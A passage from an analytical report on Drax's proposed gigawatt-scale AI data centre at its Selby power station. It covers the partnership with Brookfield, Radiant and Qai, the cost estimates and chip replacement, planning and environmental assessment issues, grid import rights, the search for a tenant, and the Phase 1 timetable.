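A long contract to supply a data centre could keep some of those units running. Based on Gardiner's figures for the new contract, generating each TWh takes about half a million tonnes of pellets. A data centre taking a steady 500 MW would use 4.4 TWh a year, which would require 2.2 million tonnes of pellets. This is slightly more than the southern US plants can make, so one customer could support both the power station and the pellet business after the subsidy ends.

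Drax has not published a price for the electricity. To earn £150 million a year, the middle of its range for the power station under the subsidy, it would have to make about £34 on each MWh sold to a 500 MW data centre, after fuel and all other running costs. If Phases 2 and 3 together took 1.1 GW, Drax would need about £16 per MWh.

The data centre could also bring in money before Drax sold any electricity to it. Gardiner told analysts that he expected it to be largely "a source of capital". Drax would sell "powered land", meaning a site that already has an electricity connection, and then sign a long-term contract to supply the customer. Drax would have to invest some of its own money in the later phases, but the developer and its backers would presumably pay for most of the buildings and computers. This suits a company that has already committed most of its growth budget, whereas batteries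 and solar farms need money up front and earn it back over many years.

Phase 1, supplied from the grid, would do little for the biomass units. A Barclays analyst asked Gardiner whether Drax could later switch it to a direct supply. He didn't rule it out, but said that 100 MW was too little to support even one unit. Drax would get income from the land and connection, and a first customer on the site, which might make the larger phases easier to sell.

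The same analyst asked whether biomass would be too expensive for a data centre. Gardiner said electricity supplied directly from the power station would cost much less than electricity from the grid. He admitted that a data centre with its own gas-fired power could be cheaper still, but thought it would be difficult to get one running before 2030. That argument is good for Phase 2 but weaker for Phase 3, because developers will have had more time to build gas plants by 2031, when Drax most needs the income.

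Drax's lenders may also have mixed feelings. When Drax announced the Bluefield deal, the credit rating agency S&P welcomed its "continued shift away from subsidised biomass generation". Another agency, DBRS, liked that Drax would depend slightly less on its main power station. A data centre contract could address part of S&P's concern by replacing a subsidy with a paying customer. But it would also tie more of Drax's future income to one site and one fuel, and perhaps to a single customer.

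Drax is also exploring new power generation at the site that could use the 1.4 GW of grid access the biomass units don't need, though not until the 2030s. Gardiner has not ruled out gas there, but he told analysts it would mean building a new power station or carrying out a very large refurbishment. Neither option would use the biomass units.

The data centre was also much less certain than Drax's other investments. By July the owners of all five battery projects had made their final investment decisions, while in mid-September Drax was still preparing the planning application for Phase 1. It had told analysts in February that it was working with a developer, which was talking to several possible customers, but it had not named any of them.

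## November 2026: the agreement and what each partner does

In mid-September 2026, Drax was still describing a large data centre at the power station as a long-term option. By 3 November it had partners, and its stock market statement that day, *Strategic partnership for GW-scale data centre*, gave the first quarter of 2028 as the target for starting Phase 1. The statement kept the three phases of Drax's earlier plan. Brookfield estimated that the total investment could exceed £20 billion, including £2.5 billion for Phase 1.

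Drax's website describes Phase 2 as an ambition to "ramp up to 500MW", which would give the site a total of 500 MW by 2031. In the statement, Phase 2 adds 500 MW to the first 100 MW, for a total of 600 MW. Drax probably means 600 MW, because that matches what Gardiner told analysts in February.

### What the companies signed

Drax, Brookfield and Radiant will "jointly develop, deliver and operate" the data centre, according to Drax's press release, which Biomass Magazine published under the headline *Drax, Brookfield, Radiant and Qai announce £20 billion partnership*. Qai belongs to the Qatari state's investment fund and is taking part through a joint venture with Brookfield.

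The website uses more cautious wording, describing what Drax signed as "an agreement to develop a strategic partnership". The companies have therefore agreed to work on the project together but have not committed to building it. The £20 billion is Brookfield's estimate of what the whole scheme might cost, including chips, and nobody has promised to spend it.

The companies have yet to negotiate the commercial agreements for Phase 1, and any of them could still decide not to invest. Drax calls the later phases ambitions.

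Early agreements between developers often stop the parties from negotiating with anyone else for a fixed period and set out who pays for design and planning work. Neither term appears on Drax's web page. Exclusivity would be important if Radiant couldn't find a customer, because Drax might want to offer the site to another developer.

Drax and Brookfield also expect to set up a voluntary fund for communities near the power station. It would be separate from anything the planning authorities require and from Drax's existing local grants. They have not given an amount for it, and plan to consult residents about how it should work.

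### Drax: land, power and planning

Nexithon Technologies' *Drax Turns a 4 GW Grid Connection Into a £20 Billion AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the partners would divide the work. Drax would provide the land, obtain planning permission and connect the data centre to its electricity supply. This is close to what Gardiner outlined in December 2025.

Drax's web page gives no figure for a shareholding or a cash contribution. The company has little room to fund either, with about £0.4 billion left in its growth budget and its debts above their usual limit. If it took 10% of a £2.5 billion first phase and the partners borrowed 60% of the cost, Drax would have to contribute £100 million of the remaining £1 billion, which looks affordable. On the same assumptions, 10% of a £20 billion scheme would cost it £800 million, twice what remains in the growth budget.

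Drax could get around this by contributing the land and the use of its grid connection in return for shares. It would then own part of the data centre without paying much cash, but it would receive less money at the start.

How Drax would be paid is also unclear. Nexithon Technologies describes the deal as Drax renting out its grid connection, but in February Gardiner talked about selling land with a connection and then supplying electricity under a long contract. A sale would bring in money early, while rent would arrive more slowly and leave Drax owning the land. A share of the profits could be worth more than either or very little, depending on whether demand for AI computing stays strong.

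Electricity sales are unlikely to earn Drax much in Phase 1. Drax would manage the data centre's supply, which would be at most 0.88 TWh a year. If, for illustration, Drax kept £5 per megawatt-hour, it would make £4.4 million a year, a tiny fraction of what the power station earns now. Most of Drax's income from the first 100 MW would therefore have to come from the land and the connection.

### Brookfield: finance and development

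Brookfield invests its own money alongside that of its clients, mostly pension funds, insurers and governments. In November 2025 it launched an AI infrastructure programme with the chip designer Nvidia and the Kuwait Investment Authority. The programme aimed to acquire up to $100 billion of assets, including power supplies, data centres and the computers inside them. Its central fund was seeking $10 billion from investors, and co-investors and lenders were expected to provide most of the rest.

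Lenders want to know who will pay for the building over the next 10 or 15 years, so a developer that depends on borrowing needs a reliable customer before it can start construction at Selby. Brookfield's size makes financing more likely once there is such a customer, but doesn't remove the need for one.

Brookfield and Qai are to supply the Drax project with capital and experience of running infrastructure. Brookfield also owns Radiant, so in practice Drax is dealing with one investment group on both the financing and the search for customers. That should make decisions quicker, but it leaves Drax with no other partner to turn to if it disagrees with Brookfield about the value of its land or power.

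### Radiant: design and customers

Radiant, headquartered in the UK, would design the data centre and sell its capacity. Its most urgent job is to find anchor tenants, the first large customers whose commitments allow the partners to finance construction. Stan reports that Radiant will look for them before building begins.

Data centre developers commonly use one of two business models. Some lease out a building with power and cooling, and the tenant installs its own computers. Others buy the computers themselves and rent out time on them, as a cloud company does. The two models divide the risk differently. News reports at the end of 2025 described Radiant as the second kind of business, set up to lease chips in Brookfield's data centres directly to AI developers.

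Brookfield counts chips in its estimate, which would fit that model, but an estimate of the total investment in a site could also include computers that a tenant buys. According to the press release, the partners will operate the data centre jointly, which could mean anything from maintaining the cooling to running the computers.

Whoever buys the chips takes the larger risk, because newer chips can make AI computers much less valuable within a few years, while the building and the grid connection should be useful for decades. If Radiant owned the chips, it would have to earn back their cost quickly and find new customers if the first ones left. Radiant and its backers would mostly be collecting rent if the tenant owned the chips instead.

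The answer also affects who the tenant is. Radiant could itself lease the building from the joint venture and sell computing to several smaller customers. It would then be both Drax's partner and the tenant, and lenders would presumably want to see its customer contracts before treating its lease as reliable income.

### Qai: money from Qatar

Qai is an AI company owned by the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. In December 2025, Qai and Brookfield announced their joint venture, a $20 billion plan for AI infrastructure in Qatar and selected other countries. MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026) reports that the venture will provide capital for the data centre at the power station.

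The joint venture was meant to invest $20 billion, or about £15 billion at the exchange rate in Stan's article. Phase 1 would take around a sixth of that. The full scheme at Selby would cost more than the whole sum, and the venture was also supposed to build in Qatar. The partners would need to enlarge the venture or bring in other money, perhaps from lenders or from customers who buy their own chips.

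Drax says the project would strengthen the UK's "sovereign AI capability". The computers would be in Britain, where Radiant has its head office, but most of the money would come from a Canadian firm and a Qatari state company. Whether the UK gained any control over the computing would depend on the customers and the terms of their contracts, and there are no customers yet. In Action Network's letter *Stop Drax's Dirty Data Centre*, campaigners ask Brookfield, Radiant and Qai to withdraw from the partnership.

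### How the money and electricity would move

In Phase 1, the sequence would probably be as follows:

1. Radiant signs a customer. The price and length of the contract are still to be negotiated.
2. The Brookfield–Qai joint venture puts up the capital, and the partners build the data centre. Drax's web page does not give the split between Brookfield and Qai, or how much they would borrow.
3. Drax provides the site and its connection, in return for a payment that could be a purchase price, rent or shares.
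4. Electricity comes in from the grid, and Drax manages the supply. The customer's payments have to cover this electricity as well as the building and, if Radiant owns them, the computers.

Phase 2 would change the last step, because Drax would sell electricity from its own biomass units at a price it has not published.

### The share price and the investor meeting

Drax's shares rose 8.5% to 877p on the morning of the announcement, the largest rise in the FTSE 250 index of medium-sized companies, according to Hunt (2026) in *Drax unveils £20bn plans for new data centre*. That implies a price of about 808p the day before. BFM Bourse's *Drax s'envole à Londres* reported a slightly smaller rise, to 868.5p. Both rises were far bigger than the 2% that followed Drax's presentation in December 2025.

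According to Nexithon Technologies, JPMorgan analysts thought the news could make investors expect the power station to stay open after its subsidy ends in March 2031. In remarks to Bloomberg quoted by Stan, Gardiner said Phases 2 and 3 would secure the station's place in the energy system "for another 50 years". Parts of the plant have been running since 1974, so it would need a lot of new equipment to last that long.

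Both comments are about the later phases, since Phase 1 would do little for the biomass units. Investors who bought shares expecting the power station to run longer were therefore relying on the least certain part of the plan.

Government policy may also have helped the mood. The chancellor, John Healey, had announced a "British Data Centre Covenant" in his Budget speech a week earlier, under which data centres that meet tests on local jobs, investment and water would get the grid connections they need. Drax says its plan fits the criteria. But Healey also said that important data centres could, where necessary, generate their own power on site while they waited for a connection. If that works, developers elsewhere can start sooner, and an existing connection like Drax's will be worth less to them.

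Drax's *Notice of Capital Markets Day* scheduled a presentation for investors and analysts on the afternoon of 23 November, with a trading update the same day. Investors were due to have a chance to ask about the plan then. The £20 billion estimate does not include the figures that would be most useful to shareholders: the size of any stake Drax takes, the cash it has to put in and the return it expects.

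## What the £20 billion estimate covers

Brookfield's £20 billion estimate covers all three phases. Drax's stock market statement put it as "total potential investment, including semiconductor chips, could exceed £20 billion". Some reports presented this as a maximum. For example, wallstreetONLINE's *KI-Boom befeuert Energie-Aktie* (2026) described a data centre costing "up to" 27 billion dollars. Brookfield set no upper limit and promised no minimum. If the partners stop after Phase 1, the total will be nearer £2.5 billion.

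Drax told investors about the chips but left them out of its press release on the same subject. Its project page also omits them, calling the scheme a potential £20 billion investment in Yorkshire. This is a large omission because computers would probably account for at least half of the money, and most of it would go to companies overseas.

The estimate came without any workings. Drax's statement doesn't give the capacity behind the total or the size of Phase 3, and it doesn't explain whether Brookfield allowed for inflation or for replacing old computers. The estimate is more than six times Drax's market value, which was close to £3 billion after the shares rose (Sean, 2026, *Brookfield plans £20bn AI data centre at Drax power station*).

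The £2.5 billion for Phase 1 is easier to assess because it goes with a stated size and opening date, but it is not a commitment. Drax said in the press release only that the first phase "could receive" this backing. The amount will also depend on the tenant, who may want fewer chips than Brookfield had in mind, or different ones. Phase 1 is for "up to" 100 MW, so an 80 MW data centre at the same cost per megawatt would need £2 billion.

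### The cost per megawatt

The £2.5 billion figure for 100 MW works out at £25 million per MW. The £20 billion figure for 1 GW works out at £20 million per MW, or about £17 million if the finished site has the 1.2 GW that Gardiner described in February.

The later phases therefore look cheaper per MW than the first. Without Phase 1, £17.5 billion remains for another 900 MW, or £19.4 million per MW. Some saving is plausible, because the later phases might reuse roads, cables and design work from Phase 1. But 22% is a large saving, and it is more likely that £20 billion is a round number on the low side.

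Published estimates for other AI data centres suggest the same. The figures below use $1.34 to the pound, the rate in Stan's article. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The investment research firm Bernstein estimates the cost at $35 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

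| Estimate | Total per MW | Computers and networking | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drax, Phase 1 | £25.0m | not given | not given |
| Drax, all phases at 1 GW | £20.0m | not given | not given |
| Bernstein | £26.1m | £15.0m | £11.1m |
| Epoch AI, server power | £32.8m | £22.4m | £10.4m |

Epoch AI's figure is higher partly because it counts only the power that reaches the servers. Cooling and other equipment use electricity too, so a site with a 100 MW supply can't run 100 MW of servers. Epoch AI puts the cost closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, or £22.4 million per MW. Drax's statement refers to 100 MW of "compute capacity", which sounds like server power. If so, Phase 1 would be cheap by Epoch AI's standard, but if the 100 MW covers the whole facility, it would be slightly expensive.

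Nvidia has given a much higher figure of $50–60 billion per gigawatt, equivalent to £37–45 million per MW. Bernstein thought Nvidia was looking ahead to more expensive generations of chips. But Phase 1 isn't due to open until 2028 and Phase 3 will come after 2031, so the partners may well have to buy those chips.

At Bernstein's cost per gigawatt, 1 GW of data centres would cost about £26 billion and 1.2 GW about £31 billion. Brookfield's £20 billion is therefore not an inflated price for what Drax describes, but it is unclear whether the partners will build it all.

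### Buildings, equipment and chips

Bernstein also broke the total down by type of equipment. If Phase 1 followed the same pattern, the £2.5 billion would divide roughly like this:

| Item | Share | Phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the AI calculations | 39% | £975m |
| Networking between the computers | 13% | £325m |
| Other processors and storage | about 4% | £100m |
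| Electrical and mechanical equipment, including cooling | about a third | £830m |
| The rest, including the building | about a tenth | £270m |

British building costs give a similar answer. Nasni Consultants' *Rush to Build AI Data Centers Pushes Global Infrastructure to Limits* cites a figure from the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend of $12.0 per watt to build a data centre in London, or £9 million per MW, excluding the computers. This figure is for an air-cooled building, but AI computers usually need liquid cooling, which Turner & Townsend found added 7–10% to the cost in the United States. Adding that brings the total to just under £10 million per MW, or about £1 billion for Phase 1, which leaves £1.5 billion for the computers.

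The £1 billion figure could be much too high or too low. Turner & Townsend warns in *Data centre construction cost trends* that the costs of AI facilities vary widely and that it doesn't yet have extensive global data on them. Developers in North America are paying more, an average of $17.6 million (£13 million) per MW without chips, according to a Cushman & Wakefield figure cited by IB Interview Questions, a training site for banking applicants. *Building AI data centres at half the cost* (Loizeau, 2026) describes specialist AI cloud companies that build for roughly half the cost of a conventional cloud facility, partly by installing less backup equipment, since many AI jobs can restart from a saved point after a power cut.

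Chips are the largest cost because so many now fit into a small space. A conventional rack of computers draws 5–20 kilowatts (kW), while one filled with Nvidia's GB300 chips draws up to 142 kW. About 700 of these racks would use 100 MW. The partners would need much less floor space than for an ordinary data centre of the same power, but the machines in it would cost far more. Nvidia also keeps about 70% of its revenue as gross profit (what is left after the direct cost of making the chips).

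The power station's existing equipment can't reduce the cost by much. Transformers make up about 5% of Bernstein's total and cooling about 4%. Even if existing equipment met all of Phase 1's transformer and cooling needs, it would save around £225 million, or 9% of that phase's cost.

### Replacing the chips

Loizeau puts the life of a conventional data centre at well over 25 years and notes that GPUs lose value quickly whether or not anyone uses them. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes they often last only three years. Owners can keep them longer, but newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so on a site with a fixed power supply, old chips take up capacity that could earn more with newer ones.

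Suppose Phase 1 costs £1 billion for the building and its equipment and £1.5 billion for each set of computers. If the owner replaces the computers every five years, it will buy two sets in the first decade and spend £4 billion altogether. If it replaces them every three years, it will need four sets and spend £7 billion. Both sums assume that prices stay the same.

Epoch AI has modelled the yearly cost of a data centre with 1 GW of computers for a large American cloud company. The model spreads each up-front cost into equal yearly charges that cover the purchase and its financing. Every £100 spent on servers and networking adds £24 a year, compared with £13 for every £100 spent on the building, because the servers wear out sooner. The whole data centre costs about $13 billion a year if the computers last three years, but $7 billion if they last seven.

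On the same terms, Phase 1's computers would cost £360 million a year and the rest of the data centre £130 million. Electricity for a steady 100 MW would add about £98 million at the price Bernstein used, 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity would be a sixth of the combined cost, so a tenant might accept a fairly high price for it in return for an early start.

The short life of the chips also makes the £20 billion estimate hard to interpret. The partners would spend the money over many years, and Phase 1's first computers could be due for replacement in 2031, before Phase 3 had begun. If the estimate includes replacements, it covers less capacity than it seems to. If it covers only the first set of computers for each phase, which seems more likely, keeping the site up to date will cost far more than £20 billion. For example, if a 1 GW site had £10 billion of buildings and equipment and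 £10 billion of computers, replacing the computers once would bring the total to £30 billion.

### How much would leave the UK

Neither Drax nor Brookfield has estimated how much of the money would go to British companies, but Bernstein's breakdown allows a rough guess. Nearly all of the £1.5 billion for Phase 1's computers, which is 60% of that phase's cost, would go abroad. If the partners used Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's gross profit alone would be about £725 million, or 29% of the phase's cost.

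Most of the other £1 billion would pay for equipment too. According to IB Interview Questions, electrical systems make up 40–50% of the cost of a data centre without its chips, and cooling another 15–20%. British contractors would install this equipment, but foreign manufacturers would supply some of it. If half the money for electrical and cooling systems also went abroad, the share leaving the UK would rise to a little over 70%. If 60–75% of the cost of the whole scheme went abroad, £12–15 billion would leave the UK.

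The £20 billion figure greatly overstates the boost to the Yorkshire economy, because some of the equipment would be bought abroad. Those purchases would not be a loss to Britain in the ordinary sense, since much of the money would come from Canadian and Qatari investors. The UK would get the construction work, the remaining equipment orders and the continuing spending on electricity, maintenance and local taxes. Over ten years, the electricity for Phase 1 might be worth as much as the building and all its equipment.

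### Comparison with other British projects

The former coal power station at Cottam in Nottinghamshire looks like a close parallel. In September 2025 the American nuclear company Holtec, the energy company EDF and the property investor Tritax announced plans for data centres there, powered by small modular nuclear reactors, which are designed to be made in factories. East Midlands Combined County Authority's *Former Cottam power station to become UK's first nuclear-powered data centre* puts the redevelopment at £11 billion.

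The £20 billion estimate for Drax and the figure for Cottam don't measure the same thing. Holtec described its reactors at Cottam as a potential $15 billion (about £11 billion) project, so that figure may cover little besides the reactors. The Drax estimate includes chips, and the plan uses existing generators.

| | Drax, Phase 1 | Drax, all phases | Cottam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre capacity | up to 100 MW | more than 1 GW | not announced |
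| Sum announced | £2.5 billion | could exceed £20 billion | £11 billion |
| Includes chips | yes | yes | not stated |
| Power supply | public grid | grid, then biomass units | new nuclear reactors |
| Stage when announced | preparing a planning application | ambition | early exploration |

When Cottam's developers announced it, the project was less advanced than Drax's. EDF's UK chief executive, Simone Rossi, spoke of "exploring" the project, and Holtec expected to draw on its experience at a site in Michigan. Drax could open its first phase without building new generating capacity.

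The AI cloud company Nscale planned a third project, a data centre near London, with Microsoft as its anchor tenant. Sean cites reports from October 2026 that Microsoft had withdrawn because of delays in connecting the site to the grid. That may help Radiant, because it suggests that large customers will choose sites based on how soon power is available. Unlike Nscale, though, Radiant has not yet found a customer.

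The government wants the UK to have 6 GW of data centres by 2030, according to Drax's project page. Phases 1 and 2 of the Drax scheme would together supply a tenth of that if the partners finished them in time. Phase 1 alone would supply less than 2%.

### Jobs

Drax has not said how many jobs the data centre would create. Gardiner said the project could help to "protect hundreds of jobs". Brookfield's head of AI infrastructure, Sikander Rashid, repeated the claim and said there would also be "many" new jobs across Yorkshire, but neither explained how they arrived at these estimates.

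The "hundreds" appear to be people who already work at the power station. A data centre would protect their jobs only if the station would otherwise close or shrink and the data centre bought enough electricity to prevent that. Only Phases 2 and 3 could do that. The failed AI Growth Zone application came with a promise to help protect up to 7,000 jobs, but Drax did not repeat that number in November.

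Cottam's supporters have made more specific claims about jobs, but not much more convincing ones. The regional authority expects "thousands" of construction jobs, including those on the reactors. It also lists 15,500 new jobs and 6,800 homes among the possible future benefits. Those two figures probably refer to its wider plan for three former coal sites, since a data centre would not normally come with thousands of homes.

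Data centres need many workers during construction but few afterwards. Bernstein called their labour costs negligible and put the staff at 8 to 10 people for a 20 GW complex. That staffing figure is implausible, because security alone would require more people at a site that size. Even so, a 100 MW data centre is unlikely to employ nearly as many people as the power station next door.

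## To early 2028: approvals, grid connection and a customer for the first 100 MW

Phase 1 would take up very little of the power station's estate. Drax Power Limited, the subsidiary that runs the plant, has sent North Yorkshire Council proposals for two three-storey buildings on storage land north of the station. The buildings would total about 4,960 square metres, according to Willis's *Plans to build data centre at Drax power station*. The proposals also include access roads, loading bays, parking, and a plant room and tank for the sprinklers.

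That is a small area for 100 MW. If 4,960 square metres is the total floor space, the load would be about 20 kW per square metre. The roughly 700 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips that could use 100 MW might just fit, with limited room left for electrical and cooling equipment. If 4,960 square metres is the ground the buildings cover, three storeys would give nearly 15,000 square metres, which is more realistic. Neither area would fit the 10,000 ordinary racks, drawing 10 kW each, needed to use 100 MW. So the buildings are either for dense AI computers or for much less than 100 MW.

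### Reusing the coal plant's equipment

The transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are probably the most useful equipment left from the coal years. Drax said in December 2025 that Phase 1 would import power from the grid through transformers that had supported coal generation.

A large steam unit normally has two kinds of transformer. One big transformer raises the generator's output from around 23,000 volts to the transmission network's 400,000 volts. Smaller ones bring in electricity to run the pumps, fans and coal mills, which the unit needs before it can generate. Drax's description could cover either kind. Electricity can flow through a transformer in both directions, so the big one from a 660 MW unit could carry several times 100 MW. The smaller ones are already used to bring electricity in, but Drax might need several of them.

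Reusing transformers would mainly save time, since manufacturers often quote waits of two years or more for large new ones. But any original transformers will be over 40 years old when Phase 1 opens, because the last coal units were running by 1986. Owners start planning to replace transformers at about that age. Drax may also want some of the original ones for its plan to keep the idle turbines spinning.

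The cooling system is much bigger than Phase 1 needs. A 660 MW steam unit that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity has to get rid of roughly 800 MW of heat through its cooling water, while a data centre using 100 MW gives off about 100 MW of heat. River water is too dirty to pass through computers, so the developer would need a sealed loop of clean coolant and heat exchangers to connect it to the old system. It might instead put new coolers beside the buildings if it decides that running such large pumps for an eighth of their intended load is wasteful. Drax lists cooling among the site's attractions but has not committed to using the existing system for Phase 1.

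Most of the rest would have to be new:

- **The local electricity network.** At 400,000 volts, 100 MW is a current of about 145 amps in each conductor. At 11,000 volts, a common level for a large site, it is over 5,000 amps, which the developer would have to spread across many cables and switches.
- **Backup power.** Batteries would cover the first minutes of a power cut. Generators for a longer one would need a permit from the Environment Agency if they were large enough to run the whole site.
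- **Metering.** The data centre needs its own meter, so that its electricity counts as demand from the grid and does not get mixed up with the power station's subsidised output.

### The planning application

Drax does not seem to have submitted a full planning application by November 2026, although Willis's article describes one. In December 2025 the company told Data Centre Review that it had not applied (*Drax outlines 100MW data centre plan at Selby power station*). In July 2026 it was aiming to submit in the second half of the year, and in September it said it would do so "in the coming months". Nexithon Technologies reported on 5 November that Drax was still preparing the application.

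Willis probably saw a screening request. Before applying, a developer can ask the council whether the project needs an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a detailed study of its likely effects on the environment, such as wildlife, air and the climate. The council publishes the request on its planning website, where it looks much like an application. The documents in Willis's article described the development as "major in scale" but without "significant or complex effects on the environment", which is the argument a developer makes in a screening request.

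According to Foxglove's campaign page *North Yorkshire Council*, the council agreed with Drax that the effects would be "of local significance only" and ruled that no environmental impact assessment was necessary. Foxglove is asking people to email the council and urge it to reconsider.

Considered alone, Phase 1 gives the council a reasonable case for not requiring an EIA, because it consists of two buildings on an industrial site and would buy electricity from the grid like any other customer. But planning law does not let a developer avoid an EIA by splitting a large project into small ones. Drax can argue that Phase 1 would work even if nobody built the rest. Its opponents can point to the November agreement, in which the 100 MW is the start of a scheme more than ten times the size, whose later phases would burn wood. Their argument seems serious, and the council would be wise to answer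 it in writing before it grants permission.

Foxglove has already had some success with a similar challenge, which it brought with the charity Global Action Plan over a data centre at Iver in Buckinghamshire. The government had approved the data centre without an EIA after the council refused permission. It then admitted that a court should quash its approval, Computer Weekly reported. The council had first turned down a data centre there in September 2022, according to Computer Weekly, so the developer had spent years on the site and still lacked a secure permission. Iver is on green belt land, where the rules are much stricter than at a power station, but skipping an EIA carries a similar risk.

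Drax is using the ordinary local planning route, in which North Yorkshire Council makes the decision. Developers of large data centres can ask ministers to treat them as national infrastructure instead, but the local route should be quicker for two buildings on an existing industrial site. Drax planned to start consulting the public in November, before applying, and its project page now directs residents to a community consultation. Microsoft did the same a few miles away at Eggborough, where it used exhibition boards to invite comments on a data centre before it applied (Microsoft, 2024).

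Once Drax applies, the council has a target of 13 weeks to decide on a major development, or 16 if there is an EIA, though councils often agree longer periods with applicants. Drax's proposal to dig up the Barlow ash mound, beside the power station, has a 2024 reference number in North Yorkshire Council's *Planning application* (2024). The council approved it in September 2026, at least 20 months later. That proposal was much harder to assess, because it covers 161 hectares and extraction could continue until 2045. Two buildings should take less time, but 13 weeks is optimistic for a project that campaigners across the country are watching.

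### Local views and the community fund

Most organised opposition has come from national and international campaigns, and it is mainly about wood and carbon. Residents' views on the data centre are harder to judge, since Drax had barely begun to consult them. Objections to the ash mound project give some idea of what they may raise. Three residents objected, with concerns that included dust, noise, lighting and the loss of established woodland (Willis, 2026, *Decades of ash to be moved from Drax*). Noise and lighting could come up again, because large cooling fans run day and night and operators have to test their backup generators regularly. Three objections is few for a project that could last nearly 20 years, but a data centre may attract more attention.

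Local politicians have been more enthusiastic. The mayor, the MP and North Yorkshire Council all backed the failed AI Growth Zone application, so the council has already promoted a much larger data centre than the one it will now judge. This is legal and fairly common, because councils both encourage investment and run the planning system. The councillors on the planning committee must still judge the application on its planning merits, and opponents will look for signs that they had already made up their minds.

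The voluntary community fund should not affect that decision. In a 2019 case about a wind turbine in Gloucestershire, the Supreme Court ruled that a council could not count a developer's promised community fund as a reason to grant permission. The council can require Drax to pay for things the development makes necessary, such as road improvements, but the fund is separate.

The fund could help Drax and Brookfield more with the government. Nexithon Technologies lists investment in local communities as one of the things operators must offer under the Data Centre Covenant, along with lower electricity bills and a contribution to national security. So the two companies have a business reason to make the fund generous, but residents can't tell how much it would pay for until they name a sum.

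### The right to take power from the grid

A power station's connection agreement sets separate limits for exporting and importing electricity, so the right to export does not automatically let it import the same amount. The station must already be able to import some electricity, since it needs power to start its units, but a data centre would draw 100 MW all year.

The export and import limits are separate because the network must meet different requirements for each. The lines must be able to carry a power station's output away even when other generators nearby are producing a lot of power. They must also be able to supply a data centre at any time, even if a line is out of service and the nearest power station is off.

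With all four biomass units at full power, Phase 1 would ease the load on the grid, because the site would send out 2.5 GW instead of 2.6 GW. With the units off, which will happen more often after April 2027, the grid would have to supply the whole 100 MW. The local lines should carry this easily, because they were built to take almost 40 times as much power away from the site. NESO, which runs the grid, also has to consider whether the wider network and the country's power plants can meet the extra demand at peak times.

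Stan reports that Drax is working with the grid operator to repurpose what it already has. Drax presumably needs NESO to add around 100 MW of import capacity to its agreement, and needs the owner of the local transmission lines to approve the use of the old transformers. It has not announced that it has either.

NESO could answer fairly quickly if it treats the request as a change to an existing connection that needs no new lines. If it treats the request as new demand, Phase 1 could end up behind some of the hundreds of other data centres in the queue. Most of what Drax can offer a customer before 2031 depends on getting the quicker treatment.

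Grid connection rules are changing while Drax waits. On 6 November 2025, Ofgem published an update on demand connections and NESO asked customers in the queue for information about their projects. CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025) describes these as strong signals that reform was coming. In 2026, Ofgem proposed queue charges and the government set out a plan for a priority list.

Both changes could help Phase 1. Charges should drive out speculative projects, and Drax's partners can afford them, although they would have to pay before they had a tenant. The priority list is less certain to help, because the site doesn't have AI Growth Zone status and Drax has to hope that meeting the terms of the Covenant will get the project onto the list. If the government prioritises other sites instead, the reforms could leave Drax worse off.

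CMS also described two ideas that look less helpful to Drax. One is cheaper electricity for data centres in "the right place" for the energy system. The best candidates are areas where wind farms often have to switch off because the network can't carry their output, since a data centre there would use electricity that would otherwise be wasted. Selby is a weaker candidate because the power station there can turn down when nobody needs its power. The other idea is to let private companies build more of the high-voltage network. That would mostly benefit developers far from a substation, whereas Drax already has one of the country's largest next door.

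### Finding a customer

Radiant has to sign anchor tenants before construction starts. Drax words the condition as "an acceptable tenant", which suggests the partners could turn one down. A young AI company, for example, might want the whole 100 MW, but lenders would probably ask for a guarantee from a richer backer.

A tenant would have requirements of its own:

- **A reliable opening date.** AI companies order chips well in advance, and chips sitting in a warehouse lose value. The tenant would want compensation for delays, or the right to leave.
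- **Dependable power.** It would ask whether the old transformers give it two separate routes to the grid, so that one failure doesn't stop the computers.
- **Room to grow.** A large customer may only be interested in the first 100 MW if it also gets first refusal on the next 500 MW.
- **An acceptable environmental record.** Phase 1 would run on ordinary grid electricity, and the tenant could buy renewable power through a separate contract. It would still have its name on a building at a power station that campaigners call the country's largest source of carbon emissions.

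The last point could rule out some of the best-known technology companies, or at least make them ask for a lower price. One of them, Microsoft, also has its own site at Eggborough.

Radiant's main difficulty is that a tenant will be reluctant to sign until the planning permission and grid connection look secure, but the partners don't want to spend heavily on either until they have a tenant. Developers usually solve this with a conditional contract, in which the customer commits to the building but can leave if the approvals don't arrive by a certain date. If Radiant announced one in the first half of 2027, Phase 1 would look much more likely to go ahead.

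### The investment decisions

The companies will make their final investment decisions last, because each needs to know what it would be paying for. By then they should have planning permission, an import agreement with NESO, a signed tenant, a construction price and a contract dividing the costs and income between them.

Drax said in December 2025 that it would first need to fully assess the capital cost and investment case and settle the structure of any joint venture. It ranks possible investments by return relative to risk, so the data centre will have to compete with batteries and solar farms for any cash Drax invests. Drax's decision should be fairly easy if it contributes mostly land and a grid connection. Brookfield and its Qatari partner have more to lose, since they would supply most of the £2.5 billion.

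If one party pulled out, Brookfield could in principle replace Radiant with another operator, or Drax could look for another investor, but either change would probably delay the project by months.

### Whether Phase 1 can open in early 2028

Drax first gave a date in December 2025, when it said the data centre could be running "as soon as 2027". Bioenergy News' *Drax posts record renewable generation as it eyes data centre and storage* reports that Drax kept to that date in its annual results, but said the project still needed consents and a full investment case. As of November 2026, the target is the first quarter of 2028.

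The planned opening has moved back by between a few months and a little over a year, depending on which part of 2027 Drax had in mind. Drax was preparing a planning application in December 2025 and was still preparing it eleven months later. If it had hoped to open at the end of 2027, it has lost most of a year but moved the opening back by only three months.

There are just under 16 months between early December 2026 and the end of March 2028. The faster of the two possible timetables in the table assumes everything goes well. The slower one allows the council six months and construction 18 months, which is still quick for a large data centre.

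| Step | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Drax submits the application | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| The council grants permission | April 2027 | September 2027 |
| The partners make their investment decisions | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| Phase 1 opens | March 2028 | June 2029 |

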